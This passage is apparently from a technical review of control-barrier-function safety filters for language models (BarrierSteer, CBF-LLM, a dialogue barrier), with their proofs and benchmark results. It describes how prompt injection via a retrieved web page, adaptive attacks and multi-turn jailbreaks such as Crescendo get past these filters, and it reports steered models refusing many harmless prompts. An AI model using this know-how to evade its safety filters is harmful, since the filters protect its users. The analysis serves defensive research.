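A filter with a larger δ* is not always more robust, because the error reaches h through the same channel as the control. If a long context cut the last token's attention to the first by a factor of 1,000, L would fall and δ* would rise by about the same factor. But the filter would also need inputs a thousand times as large, and any errors proportional to those inputs would grow with them.

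### Two tokens on a circle

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on the smallest transformer that fits the theory. It has two tokens and one attention head, and each token is a point on a circle. The classifier's score, h, is the cosine of the angle between the second token and a fixed safe direction, minus 0.5. The safe set consists of angles up to 60 degrees. The minimum margin corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees and the target clearance to 37 degrees.

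They compared their filter with the one that follows from Silvestre and colleagues' theorem in 150 undisturbed trials, all starting from points that meet the theorem's conditions. No trajectory left the safe set under either filter. The median closest approach to the boundary was 0.340 with their filter and 0.080 with Silvestre and colleagues', which correspond to angles of about 33 and 55 degrees.

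In two of the 150 trials (1.3 per cent), h fell below the minimum margin, which the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes that the filter updates u continuously, whereas the program updated it at intervals. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but did not rerun the trials with shorter intervals to check.

For the disturbed trials they used the filter without tightening and chose the errors adversarially, with 40 trials for each error size.

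| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Left the safe set, δ = 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Fell below the minimum margin, δ = 0.10 | not applicable | 42% |
| Left the safe set, δ = 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Typical size of u, no disturbance | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter did better, but it lost most of its advantage at δ = 0.20. Its control effort was also 56 times as large. A typical input of 24.2 would carry the first token almost four times around the circle per unit of depth. An error of 0.10, about 0.4 per cent of that input, made 7 of 40 trials unsafe.

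These results do not confirm the budget, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. If L were 1.17 or less, an error of 0.10 would be within δ*, and the theorem would rule out breaches of the minimum margin in trials that started high enough. So either L is greater than 1.17, or some trials started too low, or the gaps between updates caused the breaches.

A truck's brakes lag behind their commands, but software adds very nearly the specified vector to a token's embedding. Some error in u can still come from rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, numbers near 24 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can introduce an error of up to about 0.06. The gaps between updates are another source, and Singh and colleagues note that their effect enters the analysis exactly as d does. In a real transformer the filter could act only once per layer, so these gaps might use up the budget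 even without any other error.

### Text as a starting point

When time is measured by layer depth, all the text is in place before a forward pass begins. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) says that the activation then evolves "with no exogenous input" unless a controller acts on it.

User messages, retrieved documents and planted instructions therefore contribute nothing to d. A context full of hostile instructions can have d = 0, just as a harmless one can, so no value of δ* limits what anyone may type.

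The budget would not cover text even if text could arrive halfway through the layers. New text would alter the vectors that the last token attends to, and so change dh/dt directly. Singh and colleagues' theorem covers only errors that act through the first token and excludes disturbances that act directly on dh/dt. They sketch what would happen if the transformer's own motion differed slightly from the model, but add that "no theorem is claimed".

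What their theorem requires of text is an admissible starting point:

h(0) > ε and dh/dt ≥ w(h(0)) at the start

With the values from the simulations, a prompt that starts at h = 0.4 passes unless the margin is shrinking faster than 0.28 per unit of depth. One that starts at 0.3 passes if the margin is not shrinking. One that starts at 0.2 passes only if the margin is growing by at least 0.115 per unit of depth, and one that starts at 0.1 or below always fails. The guarantee does not cover prompts that fail, and Singh and colleagues do not address what to do with them.

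### A web page between two passes

In the pharmacy example, suppose h stayed at or above 0.3 during the pass that produced the last token of the search call. Before the next pass begins, software appends the page (say 2,000 tokens, including the planted request for a card number) and the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The margin of 0.3 does not carry over to the new state, which has 2,000 more vectors than the old one and a last vector that belongs to a different token. The barrier function has also changed, because Silvestre and colleagues' score depends on the context, which now includes the page. The floor min(h(0), h_c) applies again with a new h(0), but neither paper relates that value to the margin before the page arrived. Without such a relation, the theorems on impulsive systems do not apply, and the designer can only compute the new starting point and check whether it is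 admissible.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever the model writes a token, since each token starts a new pass. An answer of 300 tokens needs 300 admissible starts. If one start in a thousand failed, independently of the others, about a quarter of such answers would contain at least one token without a guarantee. The filter doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the current pass. It may choose a token that is safe by the classifier's score but makes the next start inadmissible.

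Amo Alonso and Pavone describe this as a general weakness of the field. Researchers have designed controllers for the layers, the generated tokens and the exchange with the outside world, but each without regard to the others. They write that in such an arrangement "a slow loop's reference is a fast loop's disturbance". Control engineers have long had methods for coordinating nested loops, but they say nobody has yet applied these methods to language models.

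### A check before generation

The admissibility test still has advantages over a disturbance bound. An operator can compute both quantities from the prompt before the model generates anything, using about as much computation as a few evaluations of the model's equations. The test also applies regardless of who wrote the text. If an attacker tunes a page until it passes, the theorem still applies to that page. In the terms used for usable bounds, the test is checkable, and it achieves coverage by rejecting any text it does not cover. An assistant could run the test on a search result and discard the page if the page fails. An attacker could then stop the assistant from reading some pages, but that is usually less harmful than hijacking the assistant.

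The test covers only part of what the theorem assumes. The trajectory also has to remain in a region where the first token keeps its influence on the last and where the toxicity score has a non-zero slope. Singh and colleagues want the designer to verify the first token's influence in advance for every state in the region. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, a context of 2,000 tokens has a state of about eight million numbers, and each added token creates a new, larger space to verify. Their algorithm also usefully checks at each step whether the filter still has influence and reports when the certificate is unavailable, but only once the pass is under way.

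The test is also a poor detector of planted instructions, because it uses only the last token, before any layer has processed it. In a chat system this token is typically the marker that opens the assistant's turn, whatever the page contains. Singh and colleagues write the toxicity score as a function of the last token alone, so h(0) would be nearly the same for every page. The page would then affect only dh/dt, through the first layer's attention, and an instruction whose meaning emerges in later layers may barely affect the result. This does no harm in the idealised model, because the filter handles whatever the later layers do. Passing the test therefore shows only that the filter can start from this state. Failing it doesn't show that the page is dangerous either, since only the vector at the last layer produces a token, and that vector may still be safe.

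How much harm the guarantee excludes depends on the score. "Could you give me your card number?" is a polite sentence that a toxicity classifier would not flag. A designer could substitute a classifier that recognises requests for payment details, but the theorem requires a score with smooth first and second derivatives, which many classifiers lack. Singh and colleagues suggest using a smooth imitation of the classifier. If its score never differs from the original by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the imitation guarantees a margin of 0.06 on the original. Someone has to prove that the 0.04 limit holds for every possible last vector, which makes it a worst-case bound too.

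The guarantee also applies to the last vector, not the token the software draws. Sampling can pick an unlikely token that the classifier would have rated badly. Singh and colleagues list sampling among the features of real systems that their model leaves out, along with separate layers, finite precision and the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones. They make no claim about deployed models and leave an experiment with a pretrained model such as GPT-2 to future work. All their simulations began from admissible states, so the results don't show how many ordinary prompts or web pages would fail the test.

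## BarrierSteer: correcting hidden states token by token

The first-token filter has so far run only on two tokens moving around a circle. *BARRIERSTEER* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to trained language models with up to nine billion parameters. While the model writes its answer, the software reads the newest token's hidden state at one layer. If a learned barrier function rates that state as unsafe, the software replaces it with a corrected one. Each time step is one token, so a web page can arrive between two steps. But the equations contain no disturbance d or bound δ, because the software measures how far the state has moved before choosing a correction.

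### Learning a barrier from labelled answers

There is no formula for harmful text like the one for the truck's required gap, so Tran and colleagues learn h from examples. They take harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set that also includes methods for disguising such requests, and let the model answer them. A separate classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe. They then record the hidden state at layer 20 for every token and give it the label of the whole answer.

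In this way a few hundred requests produce about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The labels are crude, since even the word "the" in a dangerous recipe produces a state labelled "unsafe". Tran and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a hidden state summarises all the text up to its token. The share of states labelled unsafe also varies widely between models: it is 3.6 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 54 per cent for Ministral 8B.

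From these data they train four small neural networks, h₁ to h₄, each of which turns a hidden state into a number. A state counts as safe if all four numbers are at least 0. Training minimizes a loss with two parts. For a state labeled "safe", the loss is the sum of the sizes of the negative outputs. For a state labeled "unsafe", it is the amount by which the lowest output exceeds a negative target. If the outputs are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 and the target is −0.3, the loss is 0.2 for a state labeled "safe" and 0.1 for one labeled "unsafe".

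This is ordinary classifier training, and it doesn't check whether some control can always keep h from falling too fast, which is usually the hard part of finding a control barrier function. Tran and colleagues avoid that difficulty through their choice of dynamics.

### Measuring the movement instead of bounding it

In their local model the hidden state moves exactly as the control says:

dx/dt = u

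With these dynamics almost any h will do, because a large enough u can raise it as fast as necessary wherever its slope is not zero. The model's own behaviour enters only as a measurement. Let x_old be the hidden state at the previous token and x_new the one the model has just computed. The measured movement is

v = x_new − x_old

If all the barriers rate x_new as safe, the software leaves it alone. Otherwise it looks for the u closest to v that satisfies

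s·u ≥ −αh(x_new)

Here s is the gradient of h at x_new, a vector that points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and s·u is the sum of the products of matching entries. The software then replaces x_new with x_old + u. Finding the closest u under constraints of this kind is a quadratic program. With a single barrier, and if v itself breaks the constraint, the solution is

u = v + s · (−αh(x_new) − s·v)/|s|²

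This example shows a correction on a hidden state with two entries, though real ones have thousands. Let the state be (p, q) and let h = 0.6p + 0.8q − 1, so that s = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The previous state is (1, 1), where the margin h is 0.4. The model computes (0, 0.5) as the next state, where h is −0.6. The movement v is therefore (−1, −0.5), and s·v = −1.

With α = 0.1, s·u has to be at least 0.06. The movement falls short of that by 1.06, so the software adds 1.06 times s and gets u = (−0.364, 0.348). The corrected state is (0.636, 1.348), where h = 0.46. The correction cancels the part of the movement that lowered h, adds 0.06 in the direction of s, and leaves the part parallel to the boundary unchanged.

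v combines the effect of any new text with the effect of the model's own last word, and the software doesn't need to separate them. If the push were ten times as strong, the state would reach (−9, −4), where h is −9.6. The correction would grow from 1.06 to 10.96 and bring the state to a margin of 1.36. For a flat barrier like this one, no push from a safe state is too strong to correct, so there is no need to assume a δ.

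The truck's controller can't do this, because it has to choose a braking command before it knows the error, and its brakes have a maximum force. Software can write any vector into a hidden state. But with a very large correction, the later layers receive a vector that the earlier layers might never produce, and a positive h is then weak evidence about the text the model will generate.

Several barriers complicate the calculation. Tran and colleagues tried keeping only the two with the lowest values and also tried solving the program with all of them. Their preferred method merges them into one function:

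H = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + …)

H is a smooth approximation of the lowest barrier value and never exceeds it, so if H is at least 0, every barrier is too. A larger constant κ brings H closer to the lowest value. Two barriers at 0.3 and 0.5 give H = 0.287 when κ = 10, but −0.30 when κ = 1. With K barriers, the gap between H and the lowest value is at most (ln K)/κ. Tran and colleagues use κ = 100 with their four HarmBench barriers, which keeps the gap below 0.014.

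### When a page arrives

The BarrierSteer software corrects only the hidden states from which the model generates its response. The published algorithm takes its starting state from the user's request, then loops over the response tokens. It has no step for tool results.

In the pharmacy example, suppose the state has a margin of 0.4 when the model finishes its search call, and h is −0.6 after the page, as in the two-dimensional example. A programmer could keep the state from before the page as x_old. The algorithm then measures the effect of the whole page as a single movement, and the correction brings h to 0.46. The programmer could instead treat the conversation so far, including the page, as a new request. As written, the algorithm's first step then compares the request's final state with itself, so v is zero. The correction raises h by only 0.06, to −0.54, and the answer begins in an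 unsafe state.

If the starting state is unsafe, the theorem guarantees that the violation is multiplied by at most e^(−α) at each step. The violation therefore halves within about 7 tokens when α = 0.1 and within about 69 when α = 0.01. A request for a card number takes perhaps 15 tokens, so with α = 0.01 it could be complete before the violation has halved.

Neither option changes the hidden states of the page's own 2,000 tokens, and each later token still draws on them through attention at every layer. The correction at layer 20 also doesn't directly affect the next token's layer-20 state, because the model computes that state from the tokens and the layers below. The correction can influence it only by changing which token the model writes.

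The local model is also least reliable when the movement is large, because a gradient describes h only near the point where it is computed. Suppose the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with h = p² + q² − 1. The state is at (−1.2, 0), with a margin of 0.44, and a page moves it to (0.1, 0), just past the centre, where h is −0.99. At that point h increases to the right, the same direction as the movement. The constraint requires s·u to be at least 0.099, and v already provides 0.26, so the software changes nothing and leaves the state almost as deep in the unsafe region as it can be.

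The first version of the paper, from February 2026, computed h and its gradient at x_old instead. That rule would catch this case but miss others, such as a long sideways step out of a round safe set. The proof in the later version treats u as a movement from x_new, whereas the algorithm adds it to x_old. The two states may be close enough between neighbouring words for this not to matter, but there is no reason to expect that across a 2,000-token page.

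Tran and colleagues have scaled back their claims accordingly. The February theorem stated that a state starting in the safe set would stay there for all time. The later theorem covers a single local update, and in the accompanying appendix they answer "No" when asked whether the method gives a worst-case guarantee and whether one correction always reaches the safe set. The conference abstract of *BarrierSteer* describes the guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property".

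That condition largely replaces the disturbance bound used elsewhere. Someone has to show that h is correct for every state that any text can produce, rather than that no text pushes the state by more than δ. If the planted line in the pharmacy's page leads to states that the networks rate as safe, the software will measure the movement accurately but won't correct it. This is quite likely for networks trained on dangerous recipes, since a request for a card number looks nothing like one.

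### Results under attack

The main experiments cover four models and nine of HarmBench's attack methods. One of these, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes the model comply, and others use jailbreaks written by hand. A tenth attack is adaptive, so it searches for prompts that work while the steering is on. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 of 400 harmful requests and used the other 80 for the test. They also counted how often the steered models refused the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set for needless refusals.

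The table gives results for the merged barrier, at the strengths that match the paper's detailed results for each attack.

| Model | α | Nine attacks, no steering | Nine attacks, steered | Adaptive attack, steered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1 | 19.5% | 0.0% | 53% | 32% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.1 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 20% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 43% |
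| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.01 | 23.9% | 0.7% | 25% | 29% |

BarrierSteer works very well against the nine fixed attacks. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma only to decide when to add a fixed steering vector, 18.2 per cent of attacks still succeeded. When they instead removed a fixed direction from the hidden state, 12.5 per cent succeeded. The gain therefore comes largely from computing a new direction for each state, not just from detecting when to steer. BarrierSteer also adds little time, as one batch of answers took 39 seconds instead of 35.

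The adaptive results are much worse, especially for Gemma. No fixed attack succeeded against it at α = 0.01 or above, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53 to 73 per cent of the time at every strength Tran and colleagues tried, with no clear trend. They report that steering still improves on the undefended models, but warn against reading near-zero success rates on fixed attacks as absolute robustness.

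A likely reason for the gap is that the training data included the nine fixed attacks but not the adaptive one. The fixed-attack tests used new requests, but the hidden states were probably similar to those in training. Another weakness of the fixed-attack figures is that the same classifier labelled the training answers and judged the test answers. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the barriers will learn to miss it too, and the test won't detect the error.

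The barrier's effectiveness also depends on chance in training. On Ministral, the success rate of one attack, AutoDAN, averaged 6.5 per cent over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5. This is possible only if 32.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded in one run and none succeeded in the other four, so an operator who trained the barrier once could get either result.

Raising α generally makes the fixed attacks less successful, but it can also make the model much less useful. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 13 per cent but increased refusals of harmless prompts from 29 to 60 per cent. At α = 1, Qwen refused 77 per cent of harmless prompts, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 56 to 38 per cent. Ministral solved 63 per cent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test at α = 0.1 but only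 10 per cent at 0.2. Gemma and Llama degraded much less. Although the size of the correction is unlimited in principle, it is limited in practice by the point at which the model stops being useful, which differs from model to model.

In a separate experiment on Qwen, Tran and colleagues compared neural barriers with linear ones, whose boundaries are flat. They trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and violence, and tested the barriers together on 1,120 new prompts. Without steering, 22.8 per cent of the answers were harmful.

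| How the 14 barriers are combined | Neural barriers | Linear barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two lowest | 10.60% | 12.44% |
| All, in one quadratic program | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| Merged into H | 0.86% | 2.89% |

The neural barriers did better in every row, so the boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states seems to be curved. That supports using neural networks, although a single local step is reliable only for flat barriers.

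The best figure in the table also depends on an unusual setting. Tran and colleagues chose κ = 0.01 for this experiment, which allows H to be up to 264 below the lowest barrier value. Unless the barriers' values run into the hundreds, H is far below zero for almost every state, and each correction pushes the state very hard in roughly the average direction of all 14 gradients. With κ = 50, where H nearly equals the lowest value, the harmful rate was 7.6 per cent, worse than the average of 4.7 per cent for a single barrier. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger corrections more than from more accurate ones. The experiment used α = 1, the strength at which Qwen refused most harmless prompts in the other tests.

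### Filtering words instead of states

An older method leaves the hidden states alone and acts on the choice of the next token. It comes from Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, and the survey by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues groups it with the first-token model as a use of barrier functions that needs no retraining. The state is the whole text so far, and h is a classifier's score for it. The filter goes through the candidate tokens from the most to the least probable, appends each to the text and keeps those for which

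h(text with the token) ≥ γ · h(text so far)

This is the discrete-time condition with γ = 1 − a. If the text scores 0.5 and γ is 0.4, a token may lower the score to 0.2 but no further. The filter sets the probabilities of rejected tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove that, of all distributions that meet the condition, this one is closest to the model's original distribution, as measured by KL divergence.

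Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, using a classifier that tells positive text from neutral and negative text. The model added up to 30 tokens to each of 50 five-token openings from Reddit. A second language model rated the positivity of the results at 0.24 without the filter, at 0.35 to 0.39 for γ between 0 and 0.8, and at 0.66 for γ = 1. At γ = 1, the filter does not allow the classifier's score to fall. It rejected about 10,500 candidates per text at this setting, compared with a few hundred at the others, and one of the texts ended in a string of hashtags. Miyaoka and Inoue note that the classifier, which was trained on complete texts, may misjudge unfinished ones such as "It is a".

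They picked only openings that already had a positive score, and the 2025 paper explicitly assumes that the system starts in a safe state. If a retrieved page has instead brought the score to −0.6 before the filter acts, the inequality with γ = 0.8 requires a score of at least −0.48 after the next token and at least −0.06 after ten tokens. The required score approaches zero but never reaches it, so the text may stay slightly unsafe indefinitely. With γ = 1, the score may stay at −0.6. With γ = 0, which is the least strict setting when the text is already safe, the next token has to make the whole text safe.

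One token added after a 2,000-token page is unlikely to change the score of the whole text much, so there may be no token that qualifies. The published algorithm searches until it has found a fixed number of permitted tokens (30 in the experiments) and has no instruction for what to do if it exhausts the vocabulary first.

A designer could avoid this problem by having the classifier score only the model's reply. An incoming page could then not lower h. It would change the model's token probabilities, but the filter would check each token in the same way whatever the page contained. As long as some permitted token existed at every step, the reply would keep a non-negative score after any page, without requiring a bound on the text or a local model of the hidden state. However, the classifier would have to detect harm from the reply alone. A request for a card number is normal from an assistant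 that is booking a hotel room but suspicious from one that was asked for opening hours, and a classifier that ignores the context would give both requests the same score.

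## A dialogue barrier that treats user turns as a worst case

Token-by-token filters act only after a user's message is in the context. Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, put a filter in front of the model that can reject a message before it reaches the model. Each time step is one dialogue turn. Their theorem accounts for the user's next message by considering the worst one a user might reasonably send.

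The filter is meant to stop multi-turn jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages that each look harmless on their own. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a different defence, reports that human testers using several turns beat existing defences more than 70 per cent of the time, while single-message attacks beat the same defences less than 10 per cent of the time.

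### A conversation as a sequence of vectors

An off-the-shelf embedding model turns each user message into a vector of 768 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Write d_k for the vector of the k-th message. (Hu and colleagues write u and call it the control input.) A small neural network f updates the state after each message:

x_k = f(x_(k−1), d_k), starting from x_0 = 0

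A second network predicts the vector of the model's reply from x_k and d_k. Training on recorded conversations improves this prediction and forces x to retain any information from earlier messages that helps predict later replies.

The replies are only training targets. In operation the state depends on the user's messages alone, so two models that receive the same messages have the same x, even if one refuses and the other complies. This makes the filter easy to move between models. Hu and colleagues trained it on conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and then placed it in front of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama models without retraining. But the filter would miss the planted line in the pharmacy example, because it reads only user messages and that line is in a retrieved page.

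The third network predicts how safe the next reply will be. GPT-4o had rated every reply in the training conversations from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe. The network estimates the probability of each rating from the previous state and the new message, before any reply exists. With the sign reversed so that positive values are safe, its output is

m(x, d) = probability of the likeliest safe rating − probability of rating 5

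The value of m lies between −1 and 1. The formula is conservative because it compares the probability of rating 5 with that of a single safe rating, not the combined probability of all four. If rating 5 has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.15 each, m is −0.25, even though the probability of a safe reply is 0.6.

### The worst reasonable message

Let D be the set of all messages that a user might reasonably send next, given the conversation so far. The barrier function is

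h(x) = (smallest value of m(x, d) for any d in D) − η

where η is a threshold of at least 0. If h is positive, the predictor expects a safe reply to every message in D. The set D does the job of the disturbance bound δ. It names the messages to allow for instead of limiting their size, and it changes from turn to turn, since a question that would be odd at the start of a conversation may be natural later.

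The theorem requires two things at every turn:

h(x) > 0, and h(f(x, d)) > 0 for every d in D

where the second h uses the following turn's set of messages. The requirement on the present state rules out an unsafe reply to the next message. The requirement on the next state rules out a message that gets a safe reply but prepares the ground for an unsafe one. If both hold throughout, no sequence of reasonable messages leads to an unsafe reply.

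That conclusion applies to the learned networks, not the language model. One step of the proof takes a reply to be safe whenever the predictor gives a safe rating the highest probability, which is true only if the predictor is never wrong. Hu and colleagues also tested the predictor as a detector of harmful single prompts, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. It scored 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.57 on another test set, WildGuardTest. Llama Guard, a much larger safety classifier, scored 0.67 and 0.56, so the predictor did well for a small filter but fell far short of the perfect accuracy the proof assumes. The language model also draws its words at random, so the same messages can produce a safe reply in one run and an unsafe one in the next, but m has the same value in both runs.

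The set D is no easier to define. Hu and colleagues describe it as the union of reasonable queries from different attack methods and acknowledge that it is generally hard to quantify. They give no rule for deciding whether a given message belongs to it.

### From the theorem to the filter

Since nobody can search a set without a definition, Hu and colleagues make two substitutions. In training, messages from recorded attacks stand in for the worst case. A corollary justifies this by assuming that each recorded message is the most dangerous one in D, both for the reply it gets and for the way it sets up the next recorded message. The theorem's conditions then shrink to a check on the recording:

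m(x_(k−1), d_k) > η and m(x_k, d_(k+1)) > η

Gradual attacks break this assumption by design. They open with a question far from the most dangerous one available, because a more dangerous one would get a refusal. The assumption could hold only if D were too narrow to include anything more direct.

The corollary's proof also has a gap. Suppose a user can open with message A or B and follow it with C or D′, and the margins at the second turn are as follows.

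| Opening | Followed by C | Followed by D′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The recorded conversation is A, then C. C is the more dangerous follow-up to A, and A is the more dangerous opening if C comes next. If A is also the riskier opening on its own, the recording meets the assumption, and its margin of 0.2 passes the check. But B followed by D′ gets an unsafe reply. The proof requires C to be the worst follow-up to every opening, but the stated assumption only makes it the worst follow-up to A.

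The recordings come from four automated attack methods, which produced about 5,300 conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, some 2,250 of them successful jailbreaks. Training penalises the predictor if the check fails in the early turns of a conversation. It exempts the last three turns from the look-ahead penalty, on the assumption that the attacker can get a bad reply by then. Adding the look-ahead penalty reduced the success rate of one of the attacks, ActorAttack, against the filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo from 38.5 to 13.5 per cent.

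The other substitution happens while the filter is running, when it computes m for the message that has arrived instead of searching for the worst possible next message. The filter blocks the message if m is not above η. Hu and colleagues borrow this from the Q-filter in control theory, which scores a state and a proposed action together. The filter therefore establishes only that the present message looks safe, and no longer that the conversation is in a safe state.

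This is arguably an improvement because the filter enforces a bound instead of assuming one. Every message that reaches the model has m above η, whoever wrote it. The filter can also refuse any message at any time, so it doesn't need the reserve that a truck keeps because its brakes are limited. But the filter's protection now depends on whether m is accurate for messages written to get past it.

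### Margins of a thousandth

One published example shows what fine distinctions the filter has to make. An attacking program tries to get instructions for robbing a bank. It first asks about the appeal of heist films, then about their plots and how their characters plan. The values of m for the first five messages are 0.557, 0.623, 0.0010, 0.0011 and 0.217.

The sixth message asks for a hypothetical plan based on the strategies discussed so far. Its m is −0.0002, and the filter blocks it. Without the filter, the model supplies a plan, which the judge rates 5. With the filter, the attacker asks for an example from a film instead. That message has an m of 0.0009 and passes, and the judge rates the reply 3.

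The blocked message and its replacement are 0.0011 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. The margin also gives little warning of danger, since it drops from 0.623 to 0.0010 in a single turn, on a question about film characters, and recovers two turns later. If these were values of a barrier function under the discrete-time condition, a would have to be at least 0.998, which allows one step to use up almost the whole margin.

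The cause may lie in the training. With the threshold at 0, the extra penalties vanish as soon as m is above 0, so they do not push borderline messages further into the safe region. Many values then end up just above zero, and a tiny change in η reclassifies many messages. With η = 0.001, the filter would also have blocked the harmless replacement in the example.

### What the filter stops, and what it costs

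Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, using three of the attack methods from the training data. ActorAttack uses a prepared series of questions about people or things connected with the goal. Crescendo builds each message on the model's previous reply, and Opposite-day approaches the goal through its opposite.

| | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
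| GPT-4o, ActorAttack | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, Crescendo | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o, Opposite-day | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, ActorAttack | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Crescendo | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Opposite-day | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU score | 66.0 | 64.5 | 46.7 |

The filter nearly eliminates ActorAttack but lets through almost half of the Crescendo attacks that would have succeeded on GPT-4o, even at the stricter threshold. The pattern is similar on two newer models. The filter lowers Crescendo's success rate from 35 to 15 per cent on GPT-5, but only from 37 to 30 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

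With the stricter threshold, Llama's MMLU score fell from 66.0 to 46.7. A blocked question counts as a wrong answer, so the filter blocked about 29 per cent of the questions Llama would have answered correctly. The share is between 28 and 30 per cent for all five models in this test, as one would expect from a filter that uses no information about the model. On XSTest, by contrast, Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 7.8 to 9.6 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the MMLU loss to unfamiliar questions that have no conversation around them. They recommend a threshold of 0.0005. At 0.0004, the MMLU score was 60.0 and ActorAttack succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time.

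Some of the protection extends to attacks that were not in the training data. When Hu and colleagues left out ActorAttack and Opposite-day, ActorAttack succeeded against the filtered Llama 17.5 per cent of the time and Opposite-day 15.0 per cent, compared with more than 40 per cent without a filter.

Their test of an attacker who knows about the filter provides much less evidence. The attacker generated three versions of each Crescendo message and sent the one that the filter rated most dangerous. The attacker's success rate rose from 43.0 to 43.5 per cent. This attacker comes close to the worst case in the corollary, but it picks the version that the filter is most likely to block. Someone trying to evade the filter would look for messages that it rates as safe but that still advance the goal.

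### A test by the makers of a rival defence

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (August 2026) compared several defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using seven multi-turn attacks and 120 harmful goals. They used the filter that Hu and colleagues had released, with the threshold at 0. Their own defence, TRACE, trains the model to write an assessment of the whole conversation before each reply, weighing an innocent reading against a hostile one.

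| Attack | In the barrier's training data | No defence | Barrier | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | yes | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Crescendo | yes | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| ICON | no | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| AMA | no | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| FITD | no | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | no | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | no | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

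The barrier works very well against two attacks and poorly against most of the others. Miah and colleagues also estimated that it multiplied an attacker's effort per successful jailbreak by 31 for ICON and by 6.5 for ActorAttack, but by only 1.1 to 1.7 for the other five attacks.

They conclude that the barrier generalises to only some styles of attack. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the pattern, because Crescendo succeeded 60 per cent of the time despite being in the training data, and ICON almost always failed despite being absent from it.

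Miah and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had an interest in the outcome. But there is no sign that they ran the filter badly, since their figures agree with those of Hu and colleagues where the two can be compared. At threshold 0, the filter cut Crescendo's success rate by about a fifth in both tests, from 45.0 to 36.0 per cent on Llama 3 8B and from 74.2 to 60.0 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. It cut ActorAttack's rate by about 70 per cent in the original test and over 80 per cent in the outside one.

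The choice of threshold puts the barrier at a disadvantage. Raising it from 0 to 0.001 halved Crescendo's success rate on Llama in the original tests, and a threshold of 0.0005 might have improved several rows of the table. It would probably also have blocked more harmless requests. At threshold 0, the filtered model already complied fully with only 82.5 per cent of the harmless prompts in the PHTest test set, compared with 93.2 per cent without the filter and 93.0 per cent for TRACE.

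The number of attempts also affects the success rate. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, warns that a higher success rate may reflect only a larger search budget. Miah and colleagues gave Crescendo three conversations of up to ten rounds for each goal. If the three were independent and one success was enough, the 74.2 per cent success rate without the filter corresponds to about 36 per cent per conversation, and the 60.0 per cent with it to about 26 per cent. The filter would then stop more than a quarter of the conversations that would otherwise succeed, and repeated attempts would hide part of that benefit. The same calculation for X-Teaming, which had three attempts of up to seven turns, gives 55 per cent without the filter and 48 per cent with it, still a small effect.

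The comparison with TRACE is less even. TRACE was trained on conversations from five of the seven attacks, although with different goals, while the barrier was trained on only two. Neither was trained on AMA or FITD, and TRACE did better on both, by a wide margin on FITD and a narrower one on AMA. But TRACE is an eight-billion-parameter language model that generates several hundred tokens of reasoning per turn, whereas the barrier has about 115 million parameters, most of them in the embedding model.

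Another possible reason for the uneven results is that the barrier's state leaves out the model's replies. ActorAttack's questions come largely from a list prepared in advance, so the messages alone show most of what is going on. A Crescendo message may be little more than "tell me more about that", where "that" refers to something in the model's reply. This would explain the contrast between the two attacks in the training data. It fits X-Teaming less well, because that attack also prepares an outline in advance. Nobody has tested the explanation by adding the replies to the state.

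Whatever the reason, the results are evidence against using the recorded attacks as a substitute for D. The language model answered the messages from X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks, so they must be reasonable things to say at the point in the conversation where they were sent. A set built from four known attacks doesn't cover these messages, and an operator can't tell in advance which attacks it does cover.

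### Many small pushes

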